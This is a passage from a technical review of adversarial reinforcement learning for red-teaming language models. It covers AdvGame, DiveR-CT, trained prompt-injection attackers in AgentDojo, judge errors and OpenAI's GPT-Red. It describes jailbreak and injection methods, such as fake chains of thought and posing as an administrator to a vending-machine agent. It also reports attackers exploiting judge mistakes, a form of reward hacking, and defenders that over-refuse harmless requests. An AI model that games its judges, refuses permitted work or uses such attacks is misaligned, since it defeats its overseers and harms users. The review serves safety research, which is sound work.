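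They attribute this fall, from 98.8% to 69.9%, to a weaker attacker. Writing a harmless request that provokes a refusal is hard, and they suggest the Llama attacker found too few ways to do it, so the defender never learned to recognise them. Self-RedTeam's compliance with these requests also fell much further on Llama than on Qwen. Compliance rose on XSTest, which tests how models respond to alarming words rather than jailbreak-like structure.

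The attacker can't be the whole explanation, though. Two AdvGame variants trained on Llama, with the same swapped goals but different learning algorithms, complied with 78.8% and 45.6% of these requests. Training a Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would test the explanation directly. Adding harmless prompts with a jailbreak's structure to the training data is a known remedy, but AdvGame's training data omits them to keep the effect of the game itself visible.

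Llama's other weak result is on DAN, where the ASR fell by only 7 points. Three earlier defences for the closely related Llama 3 8B cut the ASR on DAN to 1% or less. But all three defended models complied with fewer harmless requests than the AdvGame model did, and one complied with only 11% of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

These benchmarks use fixed prompts, so the researchers also ran attacks that adapt to the finished defender. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly until it works. GCG searches for a string of characters, often unreadable, to add to the prompt. On Qwen, AdvGame cut PAIR's ASR from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%, while Self-RedTeam reduced them only to 37.2% and 40.3%. GCG's ASR was similar against both defenders, at 25.3% for AdvGame and 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker's prompts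 readable, so its defender had little practice against attacks like GCG.

The trained attacker is also useful in itself. With ten tries per harmful request, it broke the original Qwen on 55.6% of requests, more than PAIR or TAP but less than GCG's 61.6%. Against the original Llama it managed 34.4%, less than any of the three. Against its own training partners, it succeeded on only 11.3% of requests for Qwen and 9.7% for Llama. Because one success in ten tries is enough, individual attacks could work anywhere from 6% to 56% of the time and still produce the 55.6% figure. The paper doesn't measure how varied the attacks are, so a high success rate here is weak evidence of broad coverage.

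### What the ablations say about the attacker's goal

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time from the Qwen version to find out which ones matter. The table also includes the original model and Self-RedTeam for comparison.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
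| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Point-wise judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |

The fixed attacker learned to write in the required format but not to jailbreak the defender, so the jailbreaking reward had no influence on it. The defender trained against it still achieved almost all of the improvement on HarmBench and more than four fifths of the improvement on the other two safety tests. This defender was also much safer than Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam therefore doesn't depend on giving the attacker a better goal, although a learning attacker halved the remaining ASR on WildJailbreak.

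That last gain of 8 points could be partly due to chance, since the table gives no spread across repeated runs. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 5 points on WildJailbreak, and some ablated versions had a standard deviation of 15 points or more.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *MAGIC*, on a system with separate weights and a zero-sum safety reward. 12.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts worked on the defender trained against a frozen attacker, compared with 19.8% when the attacker kept learning. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker complied with only 81% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 95% for the other. In their system, a learning attacker mainly helped the defender keep answering harmless questions.

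In AdvGame's ablation, a point-wise judge scored each answer separately, and the higher score won. Training rewards were higher than when the judge compared answers in pairs, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards. The researchers interpret both results as signs that the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Removing the averaged weights reduced safety the most. Without them, AdvGame's defender was less safe than Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though the attacker still had its swapped goal. In a version of AdvGame trained with GRPO, however, sampling from averaged weights raised the attack success rate from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN. GRPO is meant to learn from text that the current model has just written, whereas DPO can also learn from text written by a slightly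 different model.

### Nobody has tested the reward alone

None of these ablations replaces the swapped goal with a negated one while keeping everything else the same. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the GRPO version of AdvGame, which uses numerical scores. Paulus and colleagues name two major differences, AdvGame's non-zero-sum reward and its separate weights for attacker and defender. The two methods also use different reinforcement learning algorithms and different judges. Self-RedTeam's judge is a safety classifier that rewards refusals of harmful prompts, whereas AdvGame's is a general language model that gives refusals lower scores.

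The table shows other systems' ASR on Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. AdvGRPO's figures are for its 7B attacker.

| System | Attacker's main reward | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Opposed | Shared | 31.6% → 16.8% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | Swapped | Separate | 31.6% → 14.9% | 69.6% → 22.3% | 36.3% → 31.7% |
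| AdvGame with DPO | Swapped | Separate | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO | Opposed | Separate | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% |
| MAGIC | Opposed | Separate | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% |

With GRPO, the swapped goal and separate weights together brought a large improvement over Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and small ones on the other benchmarks. On Llama, the GRPO version had an ASR below 2% on all three benchmarks, but it complied with only 45.6% of jailbreak-like harmless requests, so its low ASR came partly from refusing so often.

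MAGIC shows that an attacker with opposed rewards can still train a robust defender, which counts against any general claim that zero-sum training fails. It doesn't refute the gibberish argument, because its judge, like Self-RedTeam's, has no category for bad writing and gives the attacker a higher reward for a harmful answer. MAGIC is only loosely comparable with AdvGame, because Wen and colleagues first taught their attacker 20 rewriting strategies and used the same classifier to train the defender and to measure its safety. When GPT-4o judged adaptive attacks instead, PAIR still succeeded against their defender on 25% of requests and TAP on 36%.

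With opposed rewards, AdvGRPO also did better than AdvGame's own GRPO version on two of the three final attack success rates. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, but every version of AdvGRPO trained stably in three runs each. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares the two methods directly, but it takes AdvGame's figures from the original paper. The papers' different results before training show that their judges disagree, so even this comparison isn't like for like.

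Separating the attacker's and defender's weights may not explain much of AdvGame's lead either. La Malfa and colleagues kept Self-RedTeam's zero-sum reward but gave each role its own adapter. The attack success rate against the 7B defender stayed at 15.6% on HarmBench and rose slightly on WildJailbreak, from 72.6% to 75.6%. This is only indirect evidence, because adapters change far fewer weights than AdvGame's full training does.

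A clean test would compare two versions of AdvGame with identical models, seeds, judge, weight averaging and training time. In one, the attacker would keep its swapped goal. In the other, the judge would rank an attack higher if it led to a worse answer by the defender's own standard. Both versions would need several runs, and a newly trained attacker should test each finished defender.

Counting unreadable answers during training would show whether an attacker trained on the negated reward learns to elicit gibberish. A third version could keep the negated reward but discard any attack that wins by eliciting gibberish. If this version trained as good a defender as the swapped goal did, a readability check would be enough, and the attacker wouldn't need a separate goal.

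## How can a reward keep attacks valid and realistic?

A readability check would remove only one kind of worthless attack. A reward for success alone leaves at least four faults unpunished:

- Unreadable text: the attack is a string of characters or words that nobody would write.
- Lost intent: the attack no longer asks for what the original request asked for, so the defender's answer proves nothing about that request.
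- Impossible powers: the attack relies on something a real attacker can't do, such as writing the first words of the defender's answer.
- A fooled judge: the defender behaved well, but the judge recorded a failure.

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) describe two of these faults in an attacker they trained at an Australian bank. In one task, the attacker had to hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a detector. It could win by leaving the number out or changing a digit, because the attack would then no longer contain the given number. In other tasks, the judge credited attacks when the defender had broken a different rule from the one under test, or no rule at all.

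A system can check for the first two faults before the defender answers, which is why AdvGame checks each attack against its seed. To rule out impossible powers, the designer has to define what the attacker may do, which security researchers call a threat model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker send one message and read one reply. The attacker may not write the beginning of the defender's answer, remove its system prompt or change the format of the chat. GPT-Red's training also has validity rules. The fooled judge is the hardest fault to remove because the judge also measures success.

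### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose each attack gets scores between 0 and 1 for success, validity and novelty. Attack A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, so it usually works and is unlike earlier attacks but is barely valid. Attack B scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 |
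| Gate: success plus novelty if validity is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the reward is a sum of scores, the attacker can make up for a low validity score with a high score for success or novelty. Different weights would break this tie, but the attacker could still trade one score for another.

Beutel and colleagues multiply the scores, so the attacker gains most by improving the weakest one. Raising attack A's validity by 0.1 doubles its reward to 0.144, while raising its success by 0.1 adds only 0.008. The drawback is that against a strong defender, every attack in a group may fail outright. Every product is then zero, and the attacker learns nothing about which failures were more valid or more novel.

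A gate stops the attacker from trading one goal for another, but an attack that just misses the threshold earns no more than one that misses it by far. At the bank, an attack without the required personal data gets no reward. Mistakes in checking for the data can reward cheating or discourage the attacker from discovering ways to disguise the data, as it is supposed to do. Liu, Kemik and colleagues compared several checking methods on 800 queries from their attacker's attacks. A method that reads the text as an image and looks for a match wrongly accepted 5% of the cases where the data was missing and wrongly rejected 19% of those where it was present in disguise. The best model made each mistake in at most 3% of cases.

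A constraint sets a minimum for the average over many attacks, and the attacker maximises something else within that limit. Suppose it maximises novelty while average validity must be at least 0.5. Attack A has a validity of 0.1, and attack B is less novel but has a validity of 0.6. The attacker will write A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5, so a fifth of its attacks will be barely valid even though the constraint is met.

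Real systems mix these rules. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a format term and a novelty term to a zero-sum reward, but halves the novelty term if the attack fails. The attacker also has to name the strategy it is using. *DACE* audits these labels only after training, so the audit doesn't affect the reward and the attacker can't learn to exploit it.

### DiveR-CT: successful enough, then as varied as possible

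Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, apply a constraint to success itself. They argue that the difference between an answer with an unsafe score of 0.96 and one with 0.83 hardly matters, especially as people might consider the second one worse. Their attacker therefore has to keep the average unsafe score above a threshold and otherwise maximises novelty. In simplified notation, the objective is

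maximise over A, minimise over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0:  E[N] + λ₁( E[U] − u ) + λ₂( E[R] − r )

N combines novelty with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, U is the unsafe score, R is a readability score, and u and r are the thresholds. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust automatically during training. If u is 0.7 and the average unsafe score is 0.6, λ₁ grows and the unsafe score counts for more. If the average reaches 0.8, λ₁ shrinks towards zero, and the attacker gains more by looking for new attacks.

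The main comparison is with curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), whose reward is a weighted sum of success, readability and novelty, with fixed weights. The defender was a small GPT-2 model, and each figure is the average of three runs. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that get an answer with an unsafe score above 0.5. Higher values in the last two columns mean more varied attacks.

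| Method | ASR | Variety of wording | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CRT, success weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| CRT, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| CRT, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

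DiveR-CT's attacks are more varied than CRT's at every level of success, but the difference is small except in wording at the highest level. Only part of the difference comes from the constraint, because DiveR-CT also measures novelty differently, comparing each attack with its 16 nearest predecessors instead of all of them. When Zhao and colleagues gave CRT this novelty measure, the change closed between 36% and 68% of the gap at the lowest success level, depending on how they measured variety. Constraining readability instead of rewarding it made almost no difference.

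DiveR-CT's clearer advantage is control over the ASR, which stays close to whatever threshold the researchers choose. With CRT, they had to find suitable weights by trial. Against two Llama chat models, which are harder to break, CRT's ASR fell sharply under its default weights. DiveR-CT reached a higher ASR with more varied attacks, because its weight on success can rise when too few attacks succeed.

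A threshold should also reduce the incentive to exploit the judge, since the attacker gains little by pushing scores above it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by scoring the same attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. The success-only attacker's ASR dropped far more than DiveR-CT's. This is weak evidence, however, because the second classifier detects hate speech in Danish. In a more practical test, GPT-2 models trained to refuse DiveR-CT's attacks resisted three sets of test prompts better than models trained on attacks from CRT or the success-only attacker.

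### Rewarding an injection that leaves the user's task intact

Validity means something different for a prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes an agent send money to a stranger but also stops it from doing what the user asked, the user is likely to notice. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, therefore reward their attacker for both outcomes:

reward = 0.7 × injected task done + 0.3 × user's task done + γ × comparison score

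The attacker writes a short string that comes after a fixed, hand-written injection. The tests take place in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as banking and travel booking, where code checks whether the agent carried out each task. The comparison score comes from another language model, which estimates the probability that the new string would work better than the best one so far. Without this score, the attacker would usually learn little from a group in which every attack fails. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 by the middle of training.

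Because this reward is a sum, an attack can earn part of it without succeeding. A string that does nothing earns 0.3 if the agent completes the user's task. Early in training, a failed attack with a high comparison score can even earn more than a successful one with a low score. The falling weight on the comparison score limits this problem, since success soon has the largest effect on the reward.

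The method got an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out the injected task in 58% of trials, compared with 24% for the best hand-written template. On GPT-5-nano, the success rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. The trained attacker could query the agent up to 260 times for each pair of tasks. The comparison score mattered more against the harder target. On the banking tasks, removing it lowered the success rate from 37% to 25% on GPT-5-nano, but only from 98% to 95% on GPT-4.1-nano.

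The agents' measured completion of the user's task is also higher under attack than without one, rising from 80% to 90% on GPT-5-nano. This doesn't mean that injections help the agent, because Chen and colleagues count the user's task as intact if any of the many attempts achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's. They also don't test a version of the reward that lacks only the term for the user's task, so that term's contribution is unknown.

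An outsider who plants an email can often tell whether the agent carried out the injected action, for example because the money arrives, but usually can't tell whether it also finished the user's task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the attacker knows both is a stronger assumption. It holds for a developer testing its own agent and for an attacker who practises on a private copy.

The private copy may not be enough. Chen and colleagues took strings trained on five pairs of banking tasks and tested them on eight pairs from four kinds of work. On GPT-4o-mini, 48% of the injections worked, but the agent completed 37.5% of the users' tasks, down from 75% without an attack. Completion stayed close to normal when all the tests were banking tasks with a single injected goal. The attacker had learned to preserve the user's task mainly in the setting where it trained.

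### Against a strong defender, most rewards can be mistakes

Suppose a judge correctly labels every successful attack but also labels 3% of failed attacks as successes. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attacks as the defender gets stronger.

| Real success rate | Real successes | False successes | Rewarded attacks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 270 | 21% |
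| 1% | 100 | 297 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 97% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. Rewards become less accurate as real successes become rarer, because the judge mistakenly rewards 3% of failed attacks. At a real success rate of 1%, about three in four rewarded attacks actually failed. This matters most late in co-training, when the defender resists nearly every attack.

A false-positive rate of 3% is realistic and, if anything, low. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found false-positive rates between 3% and 10% for six judges. The judge with the 3% rate also missed 42% of real successes. With that judge, the share of mistakes in the third row would be 84%.

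The calculation treats errors as independent, but *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out that a judge that misreads one conversation may also misread similar ones. Training makes this worse because GRPO reinforces a lone false success as strongly as a real one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, from five kinds of attack on four models. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. In one comparison, an attack that simply makes many random variations of a prompt had the highest ASR according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for the judge's mistakes.

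Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people on 92% of Boreiko and colleagues' answers. Much of the difference comes from the sample, which contains only answers that had already triggered one judge and so leaves out obvious refusals. The judges are therefore better than chance in general, but an attacker's rewards come from flagged answers like these.

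### Remedies for judge errors

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal before counting that goal as broken. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, five flagged answers include at least one real success 71% of the time. Correlated errors would lower that figure. Another remedy is to multiply the reported ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. This corrects the reported rate but not the reward, because it doesn't identify which attacks were wrongly flagged. Restricting the test to the 41 goals that judges handled most consistently raised their average accuracy from under 60% to 70%, but left out the other goals.

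Adding more judges helped less than one might expect. Sometimes nearly all of them agreed on a wrong verdict, and when every other judge misread an answer, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time.

A specialised judge may do better. Liu, Kemik and colleagues found 274 cases in which their usual judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted an attack as a success even though it missed its goal. A smaller model built for yes-or-no decisions rejected 223 of them, or 81%. It rejected only about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited, so strictness alone doesn't explain the result. But a single author confirmed the 274 cases, and the researchers haven't trained an attacker with the new judge.

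Developers can also look for a judge's weak points before training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers of only punctuation up to 35% of the time, while the paper's own purpose-built judges accepted almost none. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how dangerous such an answer is from how often the model gives it and how often the judge accepts it. On mathematics problems, an answer type that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of the time would earn about one false reward per training step, or 300 over a run. A model had exploited an engineered judge at about that level.

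When code can check an attack's outcome, as in AgentDojo, most of these problems disappear. For other attacks, the most reliable remedy is still to have people read the successful ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for every attack they reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Does a realistic attack have to be readable?

The case for readable attacks is that they resemble what people would try, and that a developer can see why they work. Nasr and colleagues also consider them more dependable than strings optimised using the defender's internals, and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. They broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. On a subset of their tests, an automated text search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human competitors collectively broke every case. Their evidence against optimised strings is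 thinner, because they tried such an attack on only one defence. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attacker.

Boreiko and colleagues limit how improbable the word pairs in an attack may be, using a threshold loose enough to admit 99.9% of ordinary text. Optimised strings normally fail this test, so the researchers changed each attack to search only among texts that pass. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests answered, over ten models.

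| Attack | Designed to be readable | ASR without the limit | ASR within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search over a string | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

A test that used only the readable attacks would have missed most of these failures. But random search also wraps the request in a hand-written template, so the string alone doesn't explain its success. GCG's lead over AutoDAN is also small. A text can pass the limit and still be unreadable, because the limit requires only that neighbouring words are not too unlikely together. With a stricter limit that blocks 5% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

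Readability is also a poor test of whether a real person would send something. Boreiko and colleagues' limit rejected 69% of harmful requests in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. A reward that requires fluent English would reject such attacks, although skilled people use them. Some of Chen and colleagues' injections are nearly meaningless strings of words, and one of these worked on 70 of 949 task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent may read such a string in its inbox before any person sees it.

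The right limits therefore depend on what the attacker is for. An attacker used to estimate what ordinary users might do should write readable text and have no more access than they do. One used to find out whether a determined adversary could break the defender at all should be free to use ciphers, nonsense and the defender's internals. A failure found with unusual access is still a real weakness, though it doesn't show that an outsider could exploit it.

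For adversarial training, faithful intent and a correct verdict matter more than readability. If an attack loses its harmful intent but keeps its harmful label, the defender learns to refuse a harmless request. Training should also include unreadable attacks if the defender will face them, as AdvGame's weaker results against optimised strings suggest. For tests of agents, keeping the user's task intact matters when the attack is meant to go unnoticed. It matters less for an injection that empties a bank account, which does its damage even if the user notices at once.

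## Does it help to train against many defenders at large scale?

An attack's reward depends on which defender answers it, so the choice of defenders is part of the objective. With several defenders, the success-only objective becomes

maximise over A:  Σ w_D × E[ J(x, y) ],  where x ~ A and y ~ D(x)

w_D is the share of training that goes to defender D, and the sum runs over all the defenders. The table below gives made-up success rates for four attacks against three defenders. Three attacks each exploit a quirk of one defender, and the fourth works moderately well on all of them.

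| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of defender 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Quirk of defender 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Quirk of defender 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| General attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An attacker that trains only on defender 1 learns to exploit that defender's quirk and fails against the other two. If it trains on all three without knowing which one it faces, it learns the general attack. If it can also question the defender before attacking, it can identify it and exploit its quirk, which raises the attacker's average to 0.9.

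A population of defenders therefore doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Without probing, the best attacker still repeats a single attack, though it transfers better. Even with probing, the attacker would repeat that attack if it worked 95% of the time.

### A growing pool of attackers and defenders

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, trained attackers and defenders against pools of opponents. The game is a zero-sum conversation of three rounds. The first prompt comes from a human-written dataset, the attacker writes the next two, and the defender answers all three. A toxicity model scores every exchange. All the models in training had 3 billion parameters.

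The game starts with one attacker and one defender. A solver then repeats the following round, treating each trained model as one option in a larger game.

1. A new attacker trains against defenders drawn from the current pool. The solver has already decided how often to use each one.
2. A new defender trains against attackers drawn from their pool in the same way.
3. Both new models join their pools.
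4. The new models play against the opposing pool, which fills in a table of payoffs for every pairing.
5. The solver computes an approximate Nash equilibrium of that table. The result sets how often to use each model in the next round.

Because old models stay in the pools, neither side can win by returning to something the other has forgotten. In the earlier game of role-play and encoding, two players who answered only each other's latest choice kept repeating the same cycle. Suppose instead that the pools start with an attacker that uses role-play and a defender that guards against it. In the first round, the new attacker learns encoding, and the solver gives that attacker all the weight. In the second round, the new defender learns to guard against encoding. The table now includes all four combinations, and the solver uses each model half the time, which is the equilibrium.

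Ma and colleagues tracked exploitability, here the total that the two sides could gain by switching to their best replies. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. As in Go, these figures are only lower bounds. Over the same rounds, the success rate of the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%. The last attacker succeeded against the untrained defender about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the first attacker.

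They argue that a pool is necessary because red teaming contains many cycles, in which one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Their evidence is that the spread of payoffs rose and then fell during training. That fits the theory, but the spread would also rise if the pool simply contained both strong and weak models.

### Did the pool make the attacks more varied?

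Attackers trained against one fixed defender soon began to repeat the same word sequences, while those trained against the pool kept more variety. The attackers in the pool also differed from one another. Violence was the main topic of 26% of one attacker's prompts and 1% of another's.

The pool may not deserve the credit, because Ma and colleagues also paid for variety directly. In simplified form, a new attacker maximises

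expected toxicity score + τ × diversity of the pool with the new attacker in it

where τ sets the size of the bonus. The attackers in the comparison trained only to maximise their reward against a fixed opponent. Ma and colleagues credit both the changing opponents and the bonus, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Their attackers' success on unfamiliar models is better evidence that the pool helps, although it is evidence of transfer rather than variety. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in the third round of conversation for five of the eight models they tested.

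| Target | Attacker before reinforcement learning | Trained on one fixed defender | Pool, round 5 | Pool, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 7B | 28% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The attacker from round 12 did best on all eight models, but the one from round 5 beat the fixed-defender attacker on only three. Every new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model, so the round 12 attacker hadn't inherited the round 5 attacker's training, but it had faced a larger and stronger pool of defenders. However, Ma and colleagues picked these two attackers from the pool of attackers for the test, and they scored it with the same toxicity model that had supplied the training rewards. Some attacks ended in strings of stray symbols, which is a reason to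 check the scores with a second judge.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, trains against a population of much stronger models. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its opponents included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker and the defenders are separate models, unlike in shared-weight self-play. Training repeats seven steps.

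1. The system picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the response from a tool, and what the attack should achieve, such as sending out a secret key. The attacker receives this goal and some information about the task.
3. The attacker experiments on the defender and submits a final attack. The experiments themselves earn nothing.
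4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack and the scenario are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
6. The attacker and the defender receive their rewards.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

In step 3, the attacker has two tools. One is a terminal for writing files and running code. The other lets it probe the defender by sending a draft attack and seeing what the defender did, often with comments from judges. The attacker can then revise the draft, or write a program that tests many variants at once. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

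The threat model limits the attacker to one tool response or a few files that carry no special authority. The attacker can't edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. It normally sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter, and it may query the defender only a limited number of times. It often also sees the probability the defender assigned to each word, which an outsider usually wouldn't. Some scenarios limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's usual format.

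The rewards depend on the kind of attack. For an indirect injection, the attacker is rewarded for a valid attack that achieves its goal, and the defender for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task. If the defender ignores the injection but fails at the task, neither side has achieved what it is rewarded for. This prevents the attacker from being rewarded for merely confusing the defender, the problem that AdvGame's separate goals were meant to remove. Unlike Chen and colleagues' attacker, this one gets no extra reward for leaving the user's task intact.

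In direct injections, the attacker and defender often have opposed rewards, and code decides which side won. Their rewards are also opposed in jailbreaks, where the attacker tries to raise a harmfulness score and the defender tries to lower it. Jailbreaks go through two extra filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or similar change. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

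Giving invalid attacks zero reward works like the gate described earlier, but it doesn't help when the judge is wrong about a valid attack. Wallace and colleagues describe attackers that exploited ambiguous rules in the direct-injection tasks. In one case, a rule forbade the defender to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the checking code counted the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such exploits were common. They assessed the validity checks only qualitatively and give no error rate.

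### Smaller experiments behind the design

Wallace and colleagues tested parts of the method on direct injections before the full run. They used a model without safety training as the attacker and trained it against a smaller GPT-5 model. The attacker's success rose as it found a new kind of attack and dipped as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker then switched to another kind. Early on, it made simple attempts to override the system's instructions. Later it began to write what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, which is text that imitates the defender's private reasoning.

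They also compared three opponents for the defender: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker with the query tool, and an attacker that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on separate tests.

Saved versions of the attacker then played against saved versions of the defender from throughout the run. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just adapting to its latest opponent. Likewise, the last adversary in the nine rounds of Go also beat the earlier victims, but it used variations on a single idea. Beating many defenders therefore doesn't show that GPT-Red's attacks were varied.

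Two other findings support training against many defenders, though Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to collapse onto one strategy. In preliminary runs with a single defender that did learn, the attacker often collapsed too. Using many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness.

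### What the headline results measure

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from a rerun of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports in its launch post that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Part of that gap comes from being able to query the defender. With one attempt and no queries, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people, and it did much better once it had the query tool. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. According to a footnote in the paper, GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

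GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it. It then used made-up data to pose as a trusted administrator, and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that attacks can transfer from a simulation to a working product, though it covers only one agent.

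In a third test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each ran three times, trying to make a coding agent leak data in ten unfamiliar scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table lists each result with its test because the figures measure different things. The figures for GPT-Red's strongest attacks come from The Next Web's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026).

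| Attacks | Defender | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, in the competition's scenarios | GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in scenarios not used for training | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | An older GPT-5 | Over 90% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-5.6 | Under 23% |
| People's attacks from the competition | GPT-5.6 | None, after correcting one grading error |

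The 0.05% figure means one success in 2,000 attempts, but it covers only direct injections by GPT-Red, whose output had helped to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red's weights never adapted to that defender, although it could still revise its attacks during the competition test. In Go, repaired programs looked secure until researchers trained a new adversary against them.

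*Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning in planned stages to train a new attacker with only 4 billion parameters to inject GPT-5.6-Terra, and reports that the attacker succeeded. This doesn't contradict GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate against Sol, because the models and tests differ. It does show that a low success rate for GPT-Red isn't an upper bound for other attackers.
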